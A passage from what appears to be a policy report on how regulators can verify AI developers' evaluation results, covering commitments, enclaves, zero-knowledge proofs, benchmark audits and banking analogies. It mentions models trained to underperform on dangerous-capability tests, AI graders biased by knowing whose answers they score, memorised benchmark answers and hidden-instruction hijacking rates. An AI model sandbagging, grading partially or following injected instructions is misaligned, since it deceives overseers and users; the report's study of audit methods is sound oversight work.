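The developer sends the regulator the root and the number of transcripts. The regulator then draws transcript 3 at random, and the developer hands over T3 with the fingerprints h4, h12 and h5678. The regulator calculates h3 from T3, then uses the supplied fingerprints to calculate h34, h1234 and the root, and compares the result with the root it already has. If the developer has altered even one score in T3 since sending the root, the two roots will differ. The developer must supply three fingerprints if there are eight transcripts in total, ten if there are 1,000, and only 20 if there are a million. The developer should also add random characters to each record before hashing. Otherwise the regulator could work out a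 very short record, such as a bare 0 or 1, by hashing both possibilities.

The scheme works only if the developer commits before the regulator chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to the model itself. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test data, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions. *TRUCE* (2024) also requires a commitment from the owner of a private benchmark. The owner gives it to both auditors and model developers, and must later prove that it used the benchmark the auditors examined.

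A commitment proves that a file has not changed since a certain date, but not that its contents are true. A developer can hash an invented transcript too, and nothing in the hash tree links the transcripts to the model's weights.

### Repeating part of the test

A supervised rerun can link a reported result to the stated model. The regulator's staff watch the developer's engineers load the weights, calculate their fingerprint on the same machine and compare it with the fingerprint the developer committed to earlier. The engineers then run the tasks the regulator has drawn, using the committed settings. The weights never leave the building. The staff must inspect the loading software or bring their own, because a rigged program could fingerprint one file and run another.

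Even an honest rerun will rarely reproduce the original transcripts word for word. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random. The developer can record the seed for those random choices, but the same seed can still lead to different text because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can depend on the type of chip and the number of requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the two texts diverge from there.

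In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested one compressed model on three set-ups of ordinary processors, using 500 prompts from a multiple-choice benchmark. The model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent. Their settings included a fixed seed, and they attributed the differences to random sampling.

So the regulator is usually left with comparing success rates. Suppose the developer reported 47 percent from 1,000 attempts and the regulator gets 54 percent from a rerun of 200. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error on the difference is

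1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53/1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46/200) ≈ 0.076

The seven-point gap is within that margin, so it could be due to chance, even though the two results are on opposite sides of a 50 percent threshold.

The original transcripts can give a sharper test. The regulator can run the committed model on a recorded transcript and calculate the probability it gives each token. A transcript written by another model will usually contain more low-probability tokens. The test doesn't require reproducing the random choices, and rounding barely affects it. But two versions of a model that differ by only a little training may give almost the same probabilities.

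A successful rerun shows that the committed weights can produce results like the reported ones. To find out whether the company sells the model with those weights, the staff would also have to check the fingerprint on the servers that customers use.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

Some processors can set aside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose encrypted memory is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip measures the software that starts in the enclave and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

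The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues uses such an enclave to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a new encryption key. It publishes a signed statement that links the key to that software.
3. The developer checks the statement and uploads the weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
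4. The enclave runs the test and outputs one total score. It publishes the score in a public log with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the weights, the code and the questions.
5. When a user later wants to use the model, an enclave loads it and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise the user gets an answer and a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the test score.

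Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from the published files, compare its fingerprint with the signed one, and confirm that a given score belongs to a given model and test, all without seeing the weights or the questions. The last step also links the tested model to the model in use, which a supervised rerun doesn't do.

But the enclave outputs only a total, so nobody can re-score the individual answers. To do that, a regulator would need test code that also outputs the encrypted transcripts, or at least the root of a hash tree of them.

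The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service AWS. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times covers only the switch from a GPU to an ordinary processor, and adding the enclave multiplies the cost by a further 2.2. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so an AI agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens would take the prototype about 15 hours.

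Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that support enclaves. In 2025 they noted that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Large services have since started using enclaves. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the consultancy noze, cites a November 2025 Google document that describes enclaves on Google's own AI chips for serving its models.

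Limited memory also forced the prototype to use a compressed copy of Llama, with each weight rounded to four bits. The copy answered 51.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. For the uncompressed model, the paper gives both 54.6 and 58.9 percent, perhaps because one figure leaves out answers that the grading program couldn't read. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would not want a score from the weaker copy. The enclave can do the compression itself and sign a statement that the copy came from the full model, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well.

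The signature also depends on the hardware maker, which in the prototype was AWS. Anyone who obtained the signing key could certify a test that never happened. Schnabl and colleagues cited several published attacks on enclaves, including one that tampers with memory addressing. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 enclaves protect against. That exclusion matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because a large AI developer may have its own data centres, and therefore years of physical access to the machine that certifies its tests. The parties could repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. But each enclave would then hold the weights and questions, so breaking any one could leak them.

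### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't rely on special hardware. A model computes its answer through a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple steps. Software can turn these steps into equations that all hold only if every step is right. The developer, who knows the weights, produces a proof that it has numbers satisfying all the equations. A checker can verify the proof much faster than redoing the calculation, and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false one. The usual form is the zkSNARK, which is short and requires no back-and-forth between the developer and the checker.

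South and colleagues were early to apply zkSNARKs to test scores. In their system, the developer translates the model into equations, which also produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the test as usual, then proves for each question that a model with a certain fingerprint produced the recorded answer. It can publish all the answers with their proofs, or add a proof of the total score and keep the answers private.

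A proof of the total shows a regulator only that the developer added up correctly. A checker who has all the answers can recompute the total and also look for problems that the developer didn't report, such as a face recognition system that works better on white men than on other people.

Users can also challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested model. The developer can produce the proof hours or days later if it keeps the question and answer. South and colleagues acknowledged that a late proof is slightly weaker, because it shows that the developer has a model with the right fingerprint that can produce the answer, but not that this model produced it at the time. The system also relies on public random numbers that many people create together, and it is secure if at least one of them deleted the secret they used.

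Making these proofs took a lot of time and storage in 2024. The largest language model in the main experiments had only 250,000 parameters, and a single proof for it took about 46 minutes. The key for making proofs took up 219 gigabytes. The system needs a separate proof for each token of a language model's answer, so proving a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours, although several machines could share the work. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

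### Proving only the answer

*P4Bench*, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids most of this computation by leaving the model out of the proof. It proposes publishing the problems and having developers prove that they know correct answers without revealing them. Since the answers stay secret, they can't leak into the training data of later models.

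The method needs problems with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One type in *P4Bench* is the discrete logarithm, such as finding the exponent x for which 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The answer is 3, because 3³ is 27, which leaves a remainder of 6. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the exponent is extremely hard, but checking it is still quick.

Such a proof shows that whoever submitted it had a correct answer, but not that the stated model, or any AI model, found it. The developer could have used ordinary mathematical software. The proof is also of little use against a developer that wants its model to look weak, because the developer could submit fewer answers, and no proof can show that the model was unable to solve the rest.

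### What proofs for larger models cost in 2026

During 2026, opinions changed on whether developers can prove that a stated large model produced a given answer. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. In March, *NanoZK* (2026) split the proof into one part per layer. It measured complete layers only at sizes well below those of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and estimated the resources needed for a model of GPT-2's size.

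In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) reported the first system that proves complete answers. It proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, one of Google's smaller open models. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. The researchers reached up to 1,855 tokens per minute by splitting the work among several machines.

Liang and colleagues estimated that their proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof covers one pass through a 512-token text supplied by the auditor and shows the probability the model assigns to that text. An auditor could use it to check whether a committed model plausibly wrote a recorded transcript. To get the 131-second figure, they measured the main operations separately, partly estimated the rest from measured trends, and added up the times. They used synthetic numbers instead of a real model's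 weights. Committing to the weights in a form that such a proof can use took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held for a model with a trillion parameters, the commitment alone would take about a day and a half on one GPU.

The highest claimed speed comes from Attestable, a start-up that announced in August that it had solved the problem. Its technical post reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 but describes the results as "alpha", according to noze, which compared the post with the announcement. The company had not named its proof system, and outsiders could not rerun the measurements.

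| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One generated token | 2,781 seconds |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Complete answers | 1 minute per 86 tokens |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | One pass through 512 given tokens | 131 seconds, added up from parts |
| Attestable, according to noze | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One sequence of 16,000 tokens | 1 second per 53 tokens, unconfirmed |

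The hardware differs from row to row, so the table can't show how much faster the methods themselves have become. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains that large models remain difficult because they contain many operations that are neither additions nor multiplications, and these are inefficient to express as equations. The proofs also work with whole numbers from a limited range, so the developer has to round the model's decimals. As with the compressed Llama, the proof then applies to an approximation of the model.

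In November, Anthropic introduced FlashProve, a system it built with academic cryptographers. Anthropic suggested that proofs of this kind could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Because a developer of leading models now has its own prototype, other developers could find it harder to reject the idea as purely academic.

Regulators need proofs for only a random sample of transcripts. At the rate for Gemma 3, proving a transcript of 100,000 tokens takes about 19 hours, so proving 1,000 of them would take more than two years on the same equipment. If the developer commits to all 1,000 in a hash tree and the regulator then draws 94 at random, the proofs take about 76 days, or less with more machines. The leading companies' models are probably much larger than Gemma 3, so their proofs would take longer on the same equipment.

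### Correct calculations on the wrong inputs

Suppose the developer in the invented cyber test proves cryptographically that its released model succeeded in 470 of 1,000 attempts. Everyone can then be confident in the 47 percent. But the proof covers only the run on the 200 tasks the developer kept. It can't show whether the developer was right to drop 40 others, whether its staff put enough work into the harness, or whether an earlier run scored 53 percent. A signature from an enclave has the same limits. The regulator can reduce some of them by choosing the tasks itself after the developer has committed to the weights.

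A developer can also train a model for the test. South and colleagues warned that a company could fit a model to a benchmark and then serve that same model to users, and that the model would pass every cryptographic check but perform badly outside the benchmark. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer would instead train the model to fail.

### Agents and human graders

All these methods work best when a model receives a fixed question and a program can score its answer. An AI agent may issue hundreds of commands, and each step depends on what other machines returned. To rerun such a test faithfully, the developer would have to restore every machine to its earlier state. The developer can do this for a simulated network if it saved and committed to a copy, but not for the live internet, where a page may have changed since the first run.

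An enclave can attest to the agent's tools only if they run inside it. If the agent contacts an outside server, the enclave's signature covers the server's replies, but not whether the server worked as it should. A proof of the model's calculations has the same limitation. Suppose the agent finds the right password, but the developer's server replies "access denied". The proof will correctly show that the stated model received this reply and gave up, and the regulator would count a failure that the developer had caused.

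South and colleagues encountered a simpler version of the problem with a benchmark in which models write computer code. Proving that a model wrote a piece of code was straightforward but slow. Proving that the code passed its tests without revealing the code was much harder, because the proof also had to cover running the code and the order of all the steps. An agent repeats this cycle of writing and running code many times.

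Human grading can't be turned into equations. When experts judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, a regulator can verify cryptographically only which answer they read and which grade they gave. To help keep the grades impartial, graders can score answers without knowing which model wrote them and commit to their scores before they are told. A pilot study in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that AI models acting as graders changed some of their scores when told whose answers they were judging. The study didn't test human graders, but they may also be biased for or against a company.

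An AI grader is also a model, so its calculations can run in an enclave or have their own proof. The regulator would then know that a particular grading model had marked an attempt as a failure. Someone would still have to read the transcript to find out whether the attempt really failed.

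## Whether more detailed evidence improves audits

Reading transcripts takes a regulator far more time than reading a score. The argument for doing it is that marking errors don't show in a total, so a checker can find them only by looking at the individual attempts. The argument against it is that a checker given too much detail may read only a little of it, cite much more, and sign a report that looks more solid than it is.

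A clean test would give some auditors only the totals and others the full records, in cases where the researchers already knew the right answer. One AI experiment comes close, although its auditors were AI models. The other evidence comes from reviews of AI benchmarks and from banking and medicine, where regulators have collected unit-level records for years.

### Faulty tasks behind headline scores

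SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to report how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model sees the bug report and the code, but not the tests used to check its fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping those that seemed sound. Later, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress.

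OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description, so many valid fixes failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had different flaws.

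The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems reviewed. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are more likely among those, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower. If the other 362 problems were all sound, it would be 16.4 percent. Even then, a model that failed all 82 flawed problems could not score above 83.6 percent. The selection also made reviewers less likely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests make a problem look easy and few of those problems would be among the 138.

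OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. These make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month rise in the best score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Flawed tests had lowered scores and memorised answers had raised them, but neither effect was visible in the total score, which OpenAI stopped reporting.

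OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. In one group, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This group found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent, which could be too low because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

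The groups disagreed most about tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers saw this as the most common issue in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. Weak tests raise scores, and the best pass rate suggests that models did benefit from broken tasks. That rate, 80.3 percent, equals 587 passes, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so by their count the best model passed at least 56 broken ones. A checker therefore can't correct the score by assuming that the model failed every broken task, and needs the result for each task to remove the broken ones and recompute the rate. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

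The largest correction was to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's OpenAI-funded benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious, though it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of the problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42 percent, which matches these 147 out of the original 350.

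The 2024 subsample was random, so the way Epoch chose it can't explain why the estimated error rate rose from 5 percent to 42 percent. Epoch changed the benchmark between the two estimates, which may explain part of the increase. But the first reviewers probably also missed many errors, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. If 42 percent of the problems are faulty and a reviewer notices one fault in eight, the reviewer will report an error rate of about 5 percent, however large the sample.

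Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected problems, but the ranking of the models stayed similar. A regulator could therefore have used the faulty version to judge which of two models was better at mathematics with little loss of accuracy, but would have underestimated every model when comparing its score with a fixed threshold. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake if the test measures a hazardous skill.

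All three reviews found errors that no total score could have revealed. They don't show how often such a review is worth the effort, because organisations tend to look hardest at benchmarks they already suspect. OpenAI also benefits if its models' failures turn out to be caused by faulty tests, although its finding about memorised answers counted against its own model.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

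The benchmark reviewers could compare each task with a working fix or a correct solution. An auditor judging a developer's argument may instead get many records and have to decide which of them support it.

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how an AI auditor uses an evidence package. White-box evidence comes from a model's internal calculations, while black-box evidence comes only from what outsiders can observe. Yoo had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write ten audit reports on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, for a total of 600. Each report had to identify the issues in the passage, cite evidence for its findings and state its uncertainty. For each passage, the instructions stayed the same and only the additional evidence varied between reports.

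Human reviewers scored 240 reports from four of these versions. In the first, the auditor received key sentences and notes drawn from the passage. In the second, it received records of how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage, including labels such as "transparency" for patterns in the model's activity. The third version combined the two. The fourth was a control, in which the records of Gemma's processing came from a different passage but had the same format, and nobody told the auditor about the switch. Reviewers wrote a reference answer for each passage before seeing any reports. The table shows their average scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

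| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal records | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal records from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report when it had internal records, compared with four when it had only the notes. The reports were about as correct as those based on the notes alone, but their link to the passage was weaker in 53 of 60 cases. The auditor still cited almost ten pieces per report when the records came from the wrong passage. It used 96 percent of the readable labels in those records, slightly more than the 93 percent it used when the labels belonged to the right passage. It seems to have cited the mismatched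 labels because they sounded like policy terms.

All 60 reports in the control got the worst mark for misuse, but 39 scored at least 4 for correctness. The auditor could still read the passage, so it often reached a sensible conclusion and then supported it with irrelevant evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked whether the conclusions sounded right would have accepted most of the 39, and one who counted citations would have rated them above the reports based on notes alone.

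The wrong records also made some conclusions worse. One passage, from the EU's AI Act, exempts certain systems from the high-risk category but always includes systems that profile people. The auditor with the wrong records missed part of the rule on profiling.

Combining the notes with the internal records gave the most useful reports. They were more useful than the reports based on notes alone in 17 cases, equally useful in 40 and less useful in three. But the combined file held about 23 items, compared with three in the notes, so Yoo could not tell whether the improvement came from combining the two sources or from the greater volume and variety of evidence. Across the reviewed reports, those based on larger files tended to contain more misuse of evidence, and file size was almost unrelated to usefulness.

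The results are consistent with the concern that detail makes weak reports seem more authoritative, but the experiment left little room for detail to help. The passage alone contained everything the auditor needed, so a record of how a different model had processed it could add little. A transcript, by contrast, may be the only way to see whether an attack succeeded. The auditor was also a single small model, and Yoo did not test whether the wrong records would mislead human auditors. People can make good use of detail. METR, for instance, could identify the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey because it had information about individual answers.

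Regulators could use Yoo's control to test their own auditors by slipping a few transcripts from another model into the file and seeing who notices. If an auditor cites a planted transcript as support for a conclusion, the regulator has a reason to recheck that auditor's other citations.

### Banks' estimates and their later losses

Banking provides a stricter test, because losses on loans and trades show whether the earlier risk figures were right. A bank must fund part of its business with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses first. Banks generally find capital expensive and prefer to hold less of it. Under the international Basel rules, regulators used to sort loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. The Basel II reform, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance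 of default, and based the requirement on that estimate. For banks that chose this approach, regulators then had a risk figure for every borrower instead of a few categories.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked these figures against the German central bank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45 large ones adopted the new approach, but they had made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others awaiting approval. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, but the estimate affected its capital requirement only for loans under the new rules.

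Suppose a toolmaker has borrowed from two of these banks. Supervisors have approved the first bank's portfolio but not yet the second's, so only the first bank's estimate affects its capital requirement. Both banks estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year, so their answers should be similar. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. At a typical level of risk, a gap of this size reduces the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

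Loans with the lower estimates had similar or higher losses, and the banks charged similar or higher interest rates on them, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that the banks would have needed 34.7 billion euros (76 percent) more capital for these loans if the requirement had followed actual defaults.

Before winning approval for a model, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to validate the model every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made them hard to check. Comparing a loan's estimates before and after the switch would not have exposed the bias, because banks did not lower the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The bias was much stronger in new lending. In 2010, estimates fell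 short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the first year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it.

The banks supplied equally detailed estimates for both groups of loans, which differed in whether a low estimate saved the bank money, so the study doesn't show that detail made the reports worse. Detail helped the researchers because data on single loans let them compare two banks' estimates for the same firm. If they had only had an average for each bank, a low figure could have meant that the bank lent to safer firms. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison by having several developers and an outside laboratory score the same transcripts when only one of them has a product launch at stake.

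But the mismatch between capital requirements and losses was larger where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves, and Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler rules with less discretion could work better. They thought banks had used the freedom the rules gave them, and did not accuse them of outright fraud.

Trading losses give a quicker check on reported risk. Banks report a "value at risk", in this case the daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate figure should exceed it 0.63 times per quarter on average. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compared these figures with actual losses at 16 large banks in Europe and North America from 2002 to 2013, using 497 quarterly observations. Banks exceeded their figures 0.54 times per quarter on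 average, which is close to the expected rate. However, the average was 0.09 in the calm years up to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The low rates before and after the crisis offset the high rate during it, so the overall average didn't show that the figures had failed when they mattered most.

Banks that were short of capital had the most to gain from reporting a low risk. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. But the crisis could have produced this pattern without any underreporting, by both reducing capital and making the risk models less accurate. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the Basel rules. A bank faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement once its losses have exceeded its figure five times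 in a year. Banks that had just reached that threshold had already incurred much of the penalty and had less to lose from a sixth time. In the next quarter, their losses exceeded their figures almost five times as often as those of banks just below it. A model is unlikely to become that much less accurate between the fourth time and the fifth, so the difference suggests underreporting.

Supervisors made this check by counting the days on which the loss was larger than a single reported number, so they needed no details of the trades or the models. But the check works only after the losses have happened, and a bank that needs capital today may accept the risk of a penalty next year.

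### Records of single loans and single patients

Behn and colleagues studied estimates, but the European Central Bank has also required facts about individual loans. Since 2013, banks that want to borrow from it against securities backed by loans have had to report on every loan behind the securities, in a standard format. In *Enhancing Loan Quality Through Transparency*, Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2017) found that loans made under this rule were less likely to default and caused smaller losses when they did. This comes closer to testing the effect of more detail, because the rule changed what banks had to disclose. But the result concerns lending and doesn't show that anyone's checks improved. Banks may have lent more carefully because they knew outsiders could look at each loan.

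A detailed record can also be false. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) compared the loan-by-loan data that sellers of American mortgage securities gave investors before the financial crisis with independent credit records of the same borrowers. The sellers' data misrepresented roughly one loan in ten, for example by leaving out a second mortgage on the same house. Investors could not identify the false entries from the sellers' data alone, because doing so required a second record that the sellers did not control. For an AI test, the computers' usage logs could serve as that second record, if someone other than the developer keeps them.

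Medicines regulators differ in how much detail they get. The US Food and Drug Administration normally receives data on each patient in a company's main trials, so its statisticians can rerun the company's analysis, include patients the company excluded, or try another definition of recovery. The European Medicines Agency has mostly relied on companies' own analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot to test whether receiving raw patient data would be practical and useful.

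The two agencies often judge the same medicines, but differences between their decisions may not be due to the data, because the agencies also differ in their legal powers, staff and procedures. The pilot can show whether an agency is able to process such data and what its statisticians learn from it. But companies chose whether to take part, so the pilot provides little evidence about a company with something to hide.

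### Estimates without an outcome

A bank's estimate of a firm's risk can be checked within a year against whether the firm defaulted, and a drug's effect can be checked against whether patients in a trial recovered. Most estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are never tested against an outcome. Behn and colleagues found the bias in the banks' figures by comparing them with actual defaults, but a regulator who doubts a developer's "very low" estimate has no list of past catastrophes to compare it with. The banking studies therefore show that detailed records can expose bias when outcomes are known, but they provide much less evidence about how useful the same detail is when outcomes are unknown.

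Some of the figures behind a risk estimate can be checked against outcomes. A developer could predict how many harmful requests its filters will miss in the next three months, how often its monitors will flag an agent, or how its next model will score on a test. A regulator could then compare these predictions with the actual results, much as bank supervisors count the days with excessive losses. If a developer's predictions are usually too low, the regulator has good reason to distrust its estimates of rarer harms as well. A good record would be less informative, because the banks' figures held up well for five years before the crisis and then failed.

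### Time, secrecy and dangerous content

Checking units takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's two audits required at least 828 separate reviews for SWE-bench Verified (138 problems with six engineers each) and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro (286 tasks with five engineers each). At half an hour per review, that is more than 1,100 hours for two benchmarks, and both audits left most of the tasks unexamined. The reviewers checked whether the tasks were sound, but a regulator would also have to check a developer's runs on them.

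AI can do part of the reading. OpenAI's agents found 200 of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, with one researcher's judgement needed per task, and an AI-assisted review drew attention to the errors in FrontierMath after human reviewers had missed most of them. But people counted more faults in both cases. OpenAI's engineers found 249 broken tasks, and Epoch corrected or removed 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems after the AI-assisted review had flagged about a third. A regulator could have AI flag suspicious items, then have people confirm those and read a random sample of the rest. If OpenAI had drawn 59 of the 445 unflagged SWE-bench Pro tasks at random and found no faults, it could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the unflagged tasks were broken.

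Yoo's auditor had more responsibility than this, since it decided which evidence mattered and wrote the conclusions. A human can quickly confirm or reject an AI's claim that a test requires an unmentioned function name. Checking whether ten citations in a fluent report support its findings takes longer and may save little time compared with reading the evidence directly.

Detailed evidence also exposes test questions to more people. SWE-bench Verified came from public code, which developers use to train models, so its answers leaked into the training data. Epoch keeps all but 12 of the FrontierMath problems private, but OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the early ones. Under the terms Besiroglu and colleagues described in 2024, OpenAI could see the solutions to all of these except 50, which Epoch would select at random and withhold. Epoch could then test whether a model does suspiciously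 well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen. A regulator that gets full transcripts of a private test could also leak the questions. It would have to restrict who may read the transcripts, so fewer people could check them.

Restrictions on sharing transcripts are tightest for weapons tests, because a successful transcript may contain working instructions. A developer can redact the dangerous steps, but an expert needs them to judge whether the answer was correct. The redacted version shows little more than that the model responded at length. A regulator could instead let a few experts with security clearance re-score a random sample in a secure room and publish only the corrected success rate. Everyone else would again have only an aggregate figure and would have to trust the experts' scoring.

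## Gaming a report made of single units

A report can mislead even if every transcript in it is genuine and every score correct, because the developer decides which tests to run, what counts as one unit, which model version to test and when to stop. Honest teams also make these choices differently and get different totals. A developer games the report when it makes them to put the total on the side of a threshold that suits it, which for a dangerous capability is usually the low side. Most documented cases come from commercial benchmarks, where developers want high scores, but the same methods also work for lowering scores.

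### Choosing the tests and the unit

Suppose a developer's model scores 31, 38, 44 and 58 percent on four tests of hacking ability, and stronger safeguards apply if any score reaches 50. By leaving out the 58, the developer can report a highest score of 44 without falsifying any transcript.

It is easy to find omissions in public reports but harder to find the reasons for them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) noted that developers report no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU and MATH-500, two older benchmarks. One reason may be that several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well, but a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with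 ten on which they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for the published ones or reported them selectively. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a small effect, and it did not cover confidential tests of dangerous capabilities.

A regulator can counter selective reporting by fixing the list of tests before the developer sees any results. The list may still miss a capability that nobody thought to test, and the developer may have tried the candidate tests on an earlier model before suggesting them.

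The definition of a unit can change a rate just as much. If 12 of 1,000 conversations each contain one harmful answer, 1.2 percent of conversations contain harm. If each conversation has 20 answers, only 0.06 percent of answers are harmful. A developer can also lower an incident count by treating an agent's break-ins at three companies as one incident.

The security start-up Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could hijack AI models. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the probability of compromise across 15 attacks was 94.3 percent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If this is the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, and the attacks are independent and equally effective, each works only about 17 percent of the time. If it is the average for a single attack, an attacker who tries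 all 15 will almost certainly succeed. A regulator should therefore set the unit in advance and require the raw counts as well as the rate. It still has to judge which unit best matches the harm, because that can't be determined from the counts.

### Testing many versions and reporting one

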